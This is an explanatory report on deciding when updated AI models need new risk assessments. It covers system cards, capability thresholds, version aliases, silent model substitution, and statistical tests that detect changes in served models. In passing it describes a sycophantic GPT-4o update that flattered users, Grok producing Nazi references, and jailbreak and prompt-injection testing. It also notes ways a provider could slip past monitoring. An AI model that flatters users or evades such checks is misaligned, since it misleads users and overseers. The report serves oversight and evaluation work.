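# Deciding When an Updated AI Model Needs a New Risk Assessment

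## What can change after release, and what the first assessment covered

Companies that develop large AI models test them for serious risks before release, then keep changing them afterwards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it was added to ChatGPT in May 2024, and the model kept its name throughout. With each update, someone at the company has to decide whether the old version's test results still apply to the new one. Testing too rarely lets harmful changes reach the public unexamined, while repeating every test for every update delays improvements, including safety fixes. The first step in the decision is to identify exactly what has changed, and a deployed model has more parts than its single name suggests.

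### The parts of a deployed model

The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Training sets them in two broad stages. A very large initial run produces a base model, then post-training uses example answers and rewards to shape the model's behaviour and sometimes add capability. In post-training, OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then has the model respond to prompts and rates each response against a number of reward signals (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it). It adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. Changing the mix of signals changes the resulting model, and OpenAI keeps experimenting with the mix. A major ChatGPT update often combines many small adjustments to this process that staff have tested separately.

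Because a model's weights keep changing, engineers call a fixed version a snapshot and usually identify it by a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07. A product name can refer to more than one version at once. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one version in ChatGPT's ordinary chat and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI's safety report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two by month.

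A model's behavior can also change without any change to its weights. The system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every conversation, is probably the easiest part to edit. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting the text between the model's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. While investigating complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic removed the line four days after it shipped.

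Safety filters, often called classifiers, are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs, and they can differ depending on where customers access the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5. Customers who use it through Microsoft's Azure cloud get content filtering by default, while those who go to OpenAI directly do not get that filtering. Tools matter too, because a model that can run code or search the web can do things the same weights could not do without them.

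The last component that can change is the serving software, which sends each request to a server and picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes. In August 2025, a fault in Anthropic's serving software sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine rebalancing of traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A second fault made Claude models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. This kind of software can also cause more serious failures. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok departed from its intended behaviour and produced Nazi references. The team behind Grok blamed an update to "an upstream code path", as Engadget's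 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports.

Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer (differences between, for example, a company's chatbot and the version it sells to programmers). They observe that current governance frameworks focus mostly on the model layer. Anthropic's two episodes suggest that this focus misses a good deal, since the company had not retrained a model in either one.

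### What a pre-release assessment contains

A developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards in a system card, which some companies call a model card. The card for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 is a useful example because it covers an update but includes most of what a new model's card would.

Part of the assessment comes from OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published policy for finding and handling risks of severe harm. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' frameworks, quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology. Roughly, a model reaches it when it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wants to create a known biological threat. Nobody can test that directly.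 OpenAI assumes that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory work, including a set of 350 virology problems, and compares each score with a pass mark. The updated Sol and its smaller sibling Luna each passed three of the four, and OpenAI kept both in the "High" class. Neither model passed either of the two tests OpenAI used for the next threshold, "Critical".

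These tests aim to measure the most a determined misuser could get out of a model, so OpenAI runs them at the highest reasoning setting and, under its framework, on a variant that hardly ever refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because better prompts and tools may later draw out more capability.

Other tests measure how well the safeguards resist attack. OpenAI tests for jailbreaks by having simulated attackers try, over many turns, to persuade the model to do things it would otherwise refuse. It tests for prompt injection by planting hostile instructions in material the model reads through its tools. OpenAI ran the August jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the public product, so the score measures only one layer of the defence.

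The ordinary safety and behaviour checks cover disallowed content, factual errors, health advice and long conversations with simulated users in distress. OpenAI runs safety evaluations of this sort at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use. In the simulated conversations, the updated Sol performed about as well as its predecessor, except on self-harm, where it did worse by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI had not seen this decline in its online experiments. It released the model and said it would continue monitoring.

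Cards for flagship models are much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins its assessment against thresholds on page 71, after chapters on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. The card also includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation.

A risk assessment is a set of findings, each of which holds for a particular version of the model at a particular setting, with particular filters on or off. An update can invalidate one finding without affecting the others.

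### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An update can change an AI model's capability, which is what it can do, or its behaviour, which is what it tends to do with the ability it has. An assistant that used to get a household's tax return wrong and gets it right after an update has gained a capability. If the assistant used to point out the holes in a hopeless business plan and now calls the plan brilliant, its behaviour has changed, though it may be just as able to find the holes as before.

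The distinction matters because of how companies write their reassessment triggers, the conditions that oblige a developer to repeat some or all of a risk assessment. Most of the triggers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* depend on capability, so a new version is reassessed if it is notably more capable than the last one. This suits frameworks meant to prevent catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, because a model that lacks the knowledge to help with one cannot help, however it behaves. But a model can start encouraging people's delusions without learning anything new. And if developers measure dangerous capability on a variant that hardly ever refuses, an update that weakens the public model's refusals may not change the capability scores, even though it gives people who would misuse the model access to more of that capability.

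The two are not always easy to separate in practice. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering, which sounds like a pure change of manner. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports, from the addendum to the system card, that factual error rates were higher than in the version of three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. The score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI had already adjusted that score for length, so brevity alone does not obviously explain the fall. The model stayed in the same capability classes, with the same safeguards, so a trigger based only on gains in dangerous capability would not have prompted a new assessment.

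### When old evidence stops counting

An updated model needs a new assessment when the assessment of the earlier version is no longer good evidence about the new one. As philosophers of science recognize, a test result concerns what was tested, under the conditions of the test, and extending it to anything else requires separate support. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this to AI evaluation. To combine two findings, an evaluator needs them to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or needs separate evidence to bridge any difference. Reynolds's main concern is that using the same word for different things can hide such a difference, as when a developer tests "the model" and a customer uses "the model", but the two are different systems.

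Because the old and new versions of a model share a name, it is easy to assume that findings about one apply to the other. Checking which conditions of the first assessment have changed shows which findings are in doubt. When Anthropic added its line about length to Claude Code's prompt, the weights stayed the same, so a finding about what those weights could do in biology with a different prompt was still about the same system. Findings about coding quality in Claude Code were less certain to hold, because the conditions behind them had changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends that developers evaluate an update in the configuration they will deploy, with its memory, tool policies and workflows, since these can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

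Several real updates have tested this reasoning. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That spring Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a series of previews, which are versions released before general availability, and each new preview raised the question of which tests to repeat. Several companies also sell access through aliases, which are model names, such as those ending in "latest", that the provider can point to a different snapshot. The model behind a customer's product may therefore change while the customer's code stays the same.

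### Whether to reassess every update

The argument for reassessing every change is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are small. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle". Each of its components had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early view was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Anthropic's line about length passed weeks of testing and then failed a wider test. A rule that reserves thorough testing for changes that look important relies on the same judgement that went wrong in these cases. Small changes also add up, so after five updates, each close to the one before, the model can be very different from the assessed version.

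Repeat testing also finds problems while there is still time to fix them. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline in GPT-6.2, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, and adjusted the model's refusals in response, according to a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Small changes also matter because so many people use these models. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, so a change that harms one user in a hundred thousand would harm about 5,000 people in its first week.

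The number of changes is a reason not to reassess after every one. Prompts, filters and traffic rules change all the time, and a full assessment takes specially prepared models, expert-written tests and sometimes outside organisations. A company that reran its virology questions every time it rebalanced its servers would use its testers' time on results that were very unlikely to change, leaving less time for those that might. Tests are also noisy, so running more of them produces more false alarms for someone to investigate. Even a more selective regime slows releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements have this effect, which the company considers justified.

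Delaying an update can also harm users, because many updates are repairs. OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o by editing the system prompt late on a Sunday night. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day. A rule requiring a full assessment of every change would have blocked that edit. On 3 October 2025, the company changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and by its own figures this cut the share of poor responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which reports on the change, came out on 27 October. If OpenAI had held the update until then, people in distress would have had the worse model for another 24 days.

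The two arguments conflict only if every reassessment has to be a full one. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to that product's system prompt, and to roll out more gradually any change that might make the model less intelligent. These measures are practical and would probably have caught the line about length, but they depend on choosing the right tests. In both of Anthropic's episodes, the company's early evaluations had looked fine because they were not sensitive to what had changed.

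## Finding out which version is running and whether it has changed

People need to know that a model has changed before they can choose tests for the change. A developer can look up its own updates, but customers, outside researchers and regulators can rely only on the model's name, the provider's documents and the model's answers. Names and documents are the easiest to check, and they are probably enough for most planned changes.

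### What a model's name promises

Software that uses a model through a provider's API (its interface for other programs) has to name the model in every request. Some names refer to a snapshot, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o*, a page of developer documentation, presents as a way to lock in one version so that its performance and behaviour stay consistent. Anthropic made the same promise in the documentation for its 2025 models, and added that a version with a given date was identical on every cloud platform that sold it. Other names are aliases, which don't come with that promise.

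Suppose two customers test OpenAI's small voice model for harmful answers in December 2025. One customer's software requests the model by the alias gpt-realtime-mini, and the other's requests the snapshot gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. Both get the October version. On 13 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the alias to a version dated 15 December. From then on, the first customer's software gets the newer version, which that customer hasn't tested, with no change to its code and no error message. The second customer's software still gets the October version.

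Snapshots eventually expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced in April 2026 that it would retire the October version, and did so on 23 July. The second customer's requests then stop working, and somebody has to pick a replacement. This is a nuisance, but it clearly shows that the old test results no longer apply, a warning the first customer never got.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. These notice periods do not apply when OpenAI points an alias to a different snapshot. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's API reference, Apidog's *Open AI (ChatGPT)*, lists changes in behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible and advises customers to pin a version and write their own evaluations.

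Google's aliases end in "-latest", and Google promises in its documentation to give two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind one. On 21 January 2026 it switched gemini-pro-latest to gemini-3-pro-preview, which moved customers using the alias to a preview model without any change to their code. Google shut that preview down on 9 March, less than seven weeks later. On 19 May it released Gemini 3.5 Flash for general use and put it behind gemini-flash-latest the same day, according to a copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Two weeks' notice is less useful when the new model is released on the day of the switch, because customers without early access cannot test it beforehand. Google is more cautious on Vertex AI, its business platform, where an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

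The best-known model name that moves between versions is probably chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI launched in August 2024 to follow whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. In an older guide to its models, OpenAI offered pinned versions of everything except this one, and the model's documentation page lists only chatgpt-4o-latest itself as an available snapshot. Customers therefore had no way to keep using the version they had tested. The name gpt-4o was also an alias, but OpenAI updated it much less often. A forum reply from early 2025, in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, mentions that chatgpt-4o-latest had changed that week while gpt-4o still pointed to a version from the previous August. Two people who said they had tested GPT-4o could have used versions more than five months apart.

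OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, after three months' notice. It released the successor, chat-latest, on 5 May and had updated it five times by 24 November. The changelog entries for these updates are nearly identical, and none gives a dated version or describes the change, so a customer has to follow a link or look in ChatGPT's release notes, where OpenAI described the 28 May update as one to GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI has also changed the definition of chat-latest, from the latest "Instant" model in May to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users by August. OpenAI does recommend other models for production use and offers this one for trying out improvements.

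It can be hard to find out later when an alias was moved to a different model version. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked about this and got a list of current aliases and the dates as another user remembered them. Safety components can have aliases too. The content filter OpenAI offers customers is called omni-moderation-latest, so someone who pins the model but leaves the filter on its default name has pinned only part of the system.

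### The Gemini preview that changed under its own date

On 6 May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the date 05-06 in its name. Customers who kept requesting the earlier preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, began to receive the new one. Kilpatrick (2025) states near the end of Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) rushed out an update to his own software to support the new name before he read that far.

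The complaints are in a long thread on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. One developer had requested version 03-25 and posted the record returned with the reply, which listed the model version as 05-06. Another reported that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes because the new version spent much longer reasoning. One participant would have preferred the old name to stop working, because developers would then know at once that something was wrong instead of spending hours working out why an application behaved differently.

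Researchers who ran benchmarks under the name 03-25 after the switch measured the May model and recorded the results as March's. According to one participant, a public chart of how well models recall long stories showed nearly identical scores for the two dated previews, while a separate experimental version from March, which Google had not redirected, still had its original, much higher score.

Other participants defended Google, pointing out that it had always reserved the right to change previews without notice. The complainants accepted this but argued that, by a convention OpenAI and Anthropic followed, a date in a model's name means the version is fixed. Google does seem to have kept to its written terms, and it announced the redirection on the day it happened. But for anyone relying on earlier test results, a dated name that can be redirected is worse than an alias such as "latest",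 because people who see "latest" at least know to check for changes.

The redirection was also uneven. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer reported that the free experimental version still identified itself as 03-25 when he checked on 7 May. Others in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* compared answers on Vertex AI using a fixed random seed and the least random setting. They concluded that the March preview there was still the original, but did not post their data. So for a while, the same dated name seems to have led to different models on Google's two services. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the May preview as well, to the general release, gemini-2.5-pro.

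The field that revealed the switch is the simplest check an outsider can make, and any customer can log it with every request. But it depends on the provider filling it in accurately, and it identifies the model version while omitting much of the system around it.

### Changes that the name does not cover

In September 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering parts of their conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that sent individual emotional or sensitive messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would route some sensitive conversations this way, but the menu still showed the model the user had selected.

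This kind of routing makes ChatGPT harder to test. A researcher who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT with everyday questions would have been studying a different model from the one that answered a distressed user. OpenAI meant the switch to reduce harm, and it may well have done so, but evidence about how GPT-4o handled a crisis no longer described the responses people in a crisis would get.

Intermediaries can also substitute one model for another. After Google retired its Gemini 3 Pro preview, the hosting company Vercel kept accepting requests for it. James, a customer, became suspicious when his own benchmarks looked wrong (*does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*). He was told that Vercel had rerouted the requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep customers' applications running. The reroute suppressed the error that should have followed Google's retirement notice and prompted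 new tests.

Anthropic's postmortem described a third serving fault, besides the misdirected requests and stray Thai characters of August 2025. It was in the compiler that translates the model's calculations for Google's TPU chips. When the software selected the most probable next words, it sometimes dropped the most probable one. Whether this happened depended on conditions such as how many requests the server was handling together and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could therefore fail once and succeed the next time, and a test on a server handling few requests could easily have missed the fault.

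On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and three days later it fixed a bug in how its systems encoded images for them. It recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations. Any image test from those three days would have understated what the models could do after the fix, although their names stayed the same. Nothing suggests that the bug affected OpenAI's own risk assessment, but a rule that requires reassessment only for new models would not cover a repair like this, even though repairs can make a system more capable.

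Some changes to the serving software should make no difference to the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights. A customer who wanted to check that nothing else had changed would have had to compare the model's answers from before and after.

### GPT-4's apparent decline in 2023

The first widely read comparison of this kind went partly wrong. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The score for deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of short programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less intelligent.

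Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost capability. They noted that every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero, without either doing any arithmetic. They argued that the June version had mostly switched its default answer. In the programming test, the June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic check counted this as a failure to run. The check did not test whether the programs were correct.

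The criticism holds for the original figures but does not explain everything. Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the prime test to include equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They traced part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. That is again a change in what the model tended to do, but it still left users with fewer right answers.

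The study is also weaker evidence of hidden change than people often assume. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues later pointed out, when reviewing earlier methods, that the two versions it compared were openly different. The comparison showed that snapshots differ, which OpenAI had never denied. Finding out whether a supposedly fixed version has changed requires a test that can distinguish a real change from the model's ordinary randomness.

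### Testing whether two models are the same

Language models choose each word partly by chance, so two different answers to one prompt don't prove that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two batches of samples came from the same source.

The investigator picks a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from a trusted copy of the model, then the same number from the service being checked. A simple way to compare two answers is to count the positions where they differ. If both batches come from the same model, answers should differ about as much between batches as within them. If they differ more between batches, the investigator can test whether chance explains the gap by pooling all the answers, splitting them randomly into two new batches and measuring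 the gap again, many times. If hardly any random split gives a gap as large as the original, the two sources probably differ.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of deliberate alterations with a median success rate of 77%. In summer 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them did not match those from Meta's published weights. The researchers also released a million model answers, including some from quantised models (copies with less precise weights, which are cheaper to run), so that others could try better tests.

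Comparing whole answers every hour gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper signal. Before a model produces a token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates a probability for every token it might choose. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, called logprobs. These contain far more information than the chosen token does, because a small change to the model's weights can shift all the probabilities slightly without changing which token is chosen.

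The method sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, with its logprobs. Even these numbers wobble between identical requests, because servers process different mixtures of traffic together and run on different chips. So the investigator repeats the request, say ten times before a suspected change and ten times after, and averages the logprob of each token in each batch. With n tokens, the test score is

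S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

If one token's logprob averaged −1.20 before and −1.35 after, that token would add 0.15 to the sum. Shuffling the twenty responses between the batches then shows how often chance alone would give a score at least as high as S.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues took five small open models and made 58 altered versions of each by training it further, adding random noise or removing some weights. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The algebra test repeats 100 multiple-choice questions and measures changes in the scores.

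| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Tokens sent and received per test | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its creators' trials, presumably because many of these alterations were tiny. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so their overall accuracy does not show which is better. However, the two methods differ enormously in cost and, on some kinds of change, in sensitivity. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra test could do so only when about one in sixteen was removed, and Model Equality Testing only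 when half were.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a popular way to train a model further by adjusting a small set of added numbers. After one training step on one of the models, the LoRA version differed from the original about 3,000 times less than a version with ordinary training did. A company could therefore retrain a model with LoRA, at least briefly, without any of these tests detecting it.

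Cheap tests let Chauvin and colleagues check 189 endpoints (an endpoint is a model as served at one provider's address) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An earlier project, which ran ordinary benchmarks on five models four times a day, had stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time will do so more than once a day on average if it runs every hour, so Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and was also large in absolute terms.

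They still found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months, but had no independent record to check them against. They found none across 19 OpenAI endpoints, which fits the company's promise about snapshots. They found two across four Microsoft Azure endpoints, one of them on GPT-4o. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hosting companies are not obliged to run published weights unaltered, though customers might expect these models to be the most stable.

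### Catching outright substitution

A dishonest seller might advertise one model and supply a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting this and found that tests using only the model's text output had trouble when the change was subtle or the seller swapped models for only some requests. Token log probabilities (logprobs) gave stronger evidence when the provider supplied them.

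*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. It combined Model Equality Testing with fingerprinting, in which a classifier identifies the known model that a service's answers to prepared questions most resemble. Developers usually design fingerprints to ignore small updates, so fingerprinting can detect a substituted model but would probably miss a new snapshot of the right one. The equality tests covered eight model configurations from three sellers. At one seller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that were statistically different from the official models' answers, and fingerprinting also indicated a mismatch.

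Passing the equality test does not prove that a seller supplies the right model, because the test covers only the sampled questions. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and treat them differently. Single-letter prompts would not be hard to spot, though a provider caught doing this would lose more trust than it would have lost through an undisclosed update. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a given answer came from a given model, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes per proof even for a fairly small model, and that a much faster one needs the provider's cooperation.

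The best of the cheap methods relies on logprobs, and it is also becoming harder to use on the models that matter most for severe risks. When Chauvin and colleagues surveyed a large marketplace for AI models, 23% of the endpoints they could reach supplied logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on that marketplace stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens, which makes each test more expensive. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a year later, does not supply logprobs, so outsiders who want to monitor it have to compare its answers instead.

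### Why a detected change is not a measured risk

None of these tests can show whether a model has become more dangerous. The score measures how much the outputs have changed, and a large change may be harmless. At one provider, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in which the tokens looked different but the probabilities were the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. A new chip or a faster program can also trigger a detection.

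A harmful change may have little or no effect on the probabilities of a model's first token in response to the letter "x". If someone trained the model to drop its refusals on one narrow subject, the effect might be too small to distinguish from noise. Removing a filter that screens finished answers would not change these probabilities at all, yet it could make dangerous help much easier to get.

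Using harmful requests as the test prompts makes the measurement more relevant to risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* did this with two collections that researchers use to test whether models refuse. A positive result still means only that the answers differ. The result would be positive whether the model had begun to refuse more or less, so someone has to read or grade the answers to find out which.

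Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a cheap first check for changes, followed by a fuller investigation if it detects one. That investigation includes asking the provider what it changed. When they asked providers in June and July 2025, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

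## How much a small change can alter a model's risks

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect on a model's risks. This applies whether size is measured by the computing power spent on extra training, the number of training examples, the number of lines edited in a prompt, or the step in the version number. Developers therefore probably can't use size alone to decide which changes to test thoroughly. Some large updates left most safety results unchanged.

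### The Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) reported that the Gemini 3 version, launched on 4 December 2025, scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that test whether a model can work out unfamiliar patterns. An upgrade that Google released under the same name in February 2026 scored 84.6%. Google's announcement of the upgrade, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, also lists results in mathematics, programming, physics and chemistry, but no safety results.

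Google kept the name Gemini 3 Deep Think but changed the underlying model. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes that model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now calls the February version 3.1. So for a week, subscribers who chose Gemini 3 Deep Think were using a model that Google had not yet announced.

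| Underlying model | Ordinary mode | Deep Think mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Replacing the model added 46 points in ordinary mode. Turning on Deep Think added 14 points to the old model and 7.5 to the new one. The comparison is not exact, because the old model's 45.1% score with Deep Think used code execution. According to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, the old version of Deep Think spent about 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro to gain those 14 points.

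How large the upgrade looks depends on the test. Deep Think's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose from 41.0% to 48.4%, an ordinary improvement.

The missing safety results drew complaints. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had overlooked the system card. Google first issued a statement that it had to correct. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google then said that the added capability did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them shortly.

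Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published with the new model, reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". In four of the five risk areas, the model stayed below Google's alert thresholds, which are test scores set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. In the fifth, hacking, Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold. The new model was better at hacking but still below the capability threshold. Once Google accounted for the cost of the extra reasoning, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode.

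The card does report some large gains. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks scored against human solutions, the average rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task, the model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently.

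Google was therefore right that the upgrade crossed no new threshold. But outsiders could not know this for a week, and the ARC-AGI-2 score gave them good reason to wonder. Six months earlier, Google had handled a similar case differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), released that August, reported full evaluations, which Google ran because of "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. The evaluations showed that the model knew enough about some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios to count as having reached the early alert threshold. Google added safeguards as a precaution while it studied the question further.

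### Capability gains after the initial training run

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also provides one of the better measurements of how much capability a developer can add to a model late in development. Google gave it further reinforcement learning (training by reward) on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and parallel reasoning. It scored 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6%. Google published no figures for the extra training without the parallel reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

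*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a broader but rougher figure, an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements after the initial training run make models about three times more efficient each year. The paper treats each improvement as equivalent to a larger training run, so by that estimate a year of better tools, prompts and post-training is worth as much as tripling the computing power of the original run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that such enhancements are cheap enough for people with few resources to use.

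Training compute is a poor guide to performance even when comparing whole models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A rule that exempted updates below some amount of compute would be easy to apply, but it could exempt large improvements.

Some gains need no training by the developer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains" and sort them by source. More computing at the time of answering can help a small model catch up with a larger one. For example, a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts brought a version of Qwen with 4 billion weights level with OpenAI's o3-mini. Better systems around a model can also improve what it does. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code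 browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Special assets, such as classified data on pathogens, could add abilities that a developer without access to those assets cannot test for.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, say that most products built on these models do not extend what AI can do. But a few do, and a successful set-up is easy to copy once its design is known. A model's risk can therefore rise even if its developer changes nothing.

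Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a related argument about Deep Think when many people thought the upgrade was only a better way of running Gemini 3 Pro. He wrote that companies should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing and a very good set-up. The original assessment would then cover most of what the model could do in a mode that only spends more on computing. In his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed reporting performance as a curve against computing power, since a single score hides the trend.

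Mowshowitz thought Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with an equally good set-up from the start if outsiders could already have built one, and should have tested the new set-up separately if they could not. He also pointed out that working out how to spend $1,000 well is part of the difficulty, so selling the result ready-made gives a malicious user real help. Brown's proposal would make many later reassessments unnecessary, but only for changes the first testers had anticipated. It would not have covered the February upgrade, which turned out to use a new model.

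### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

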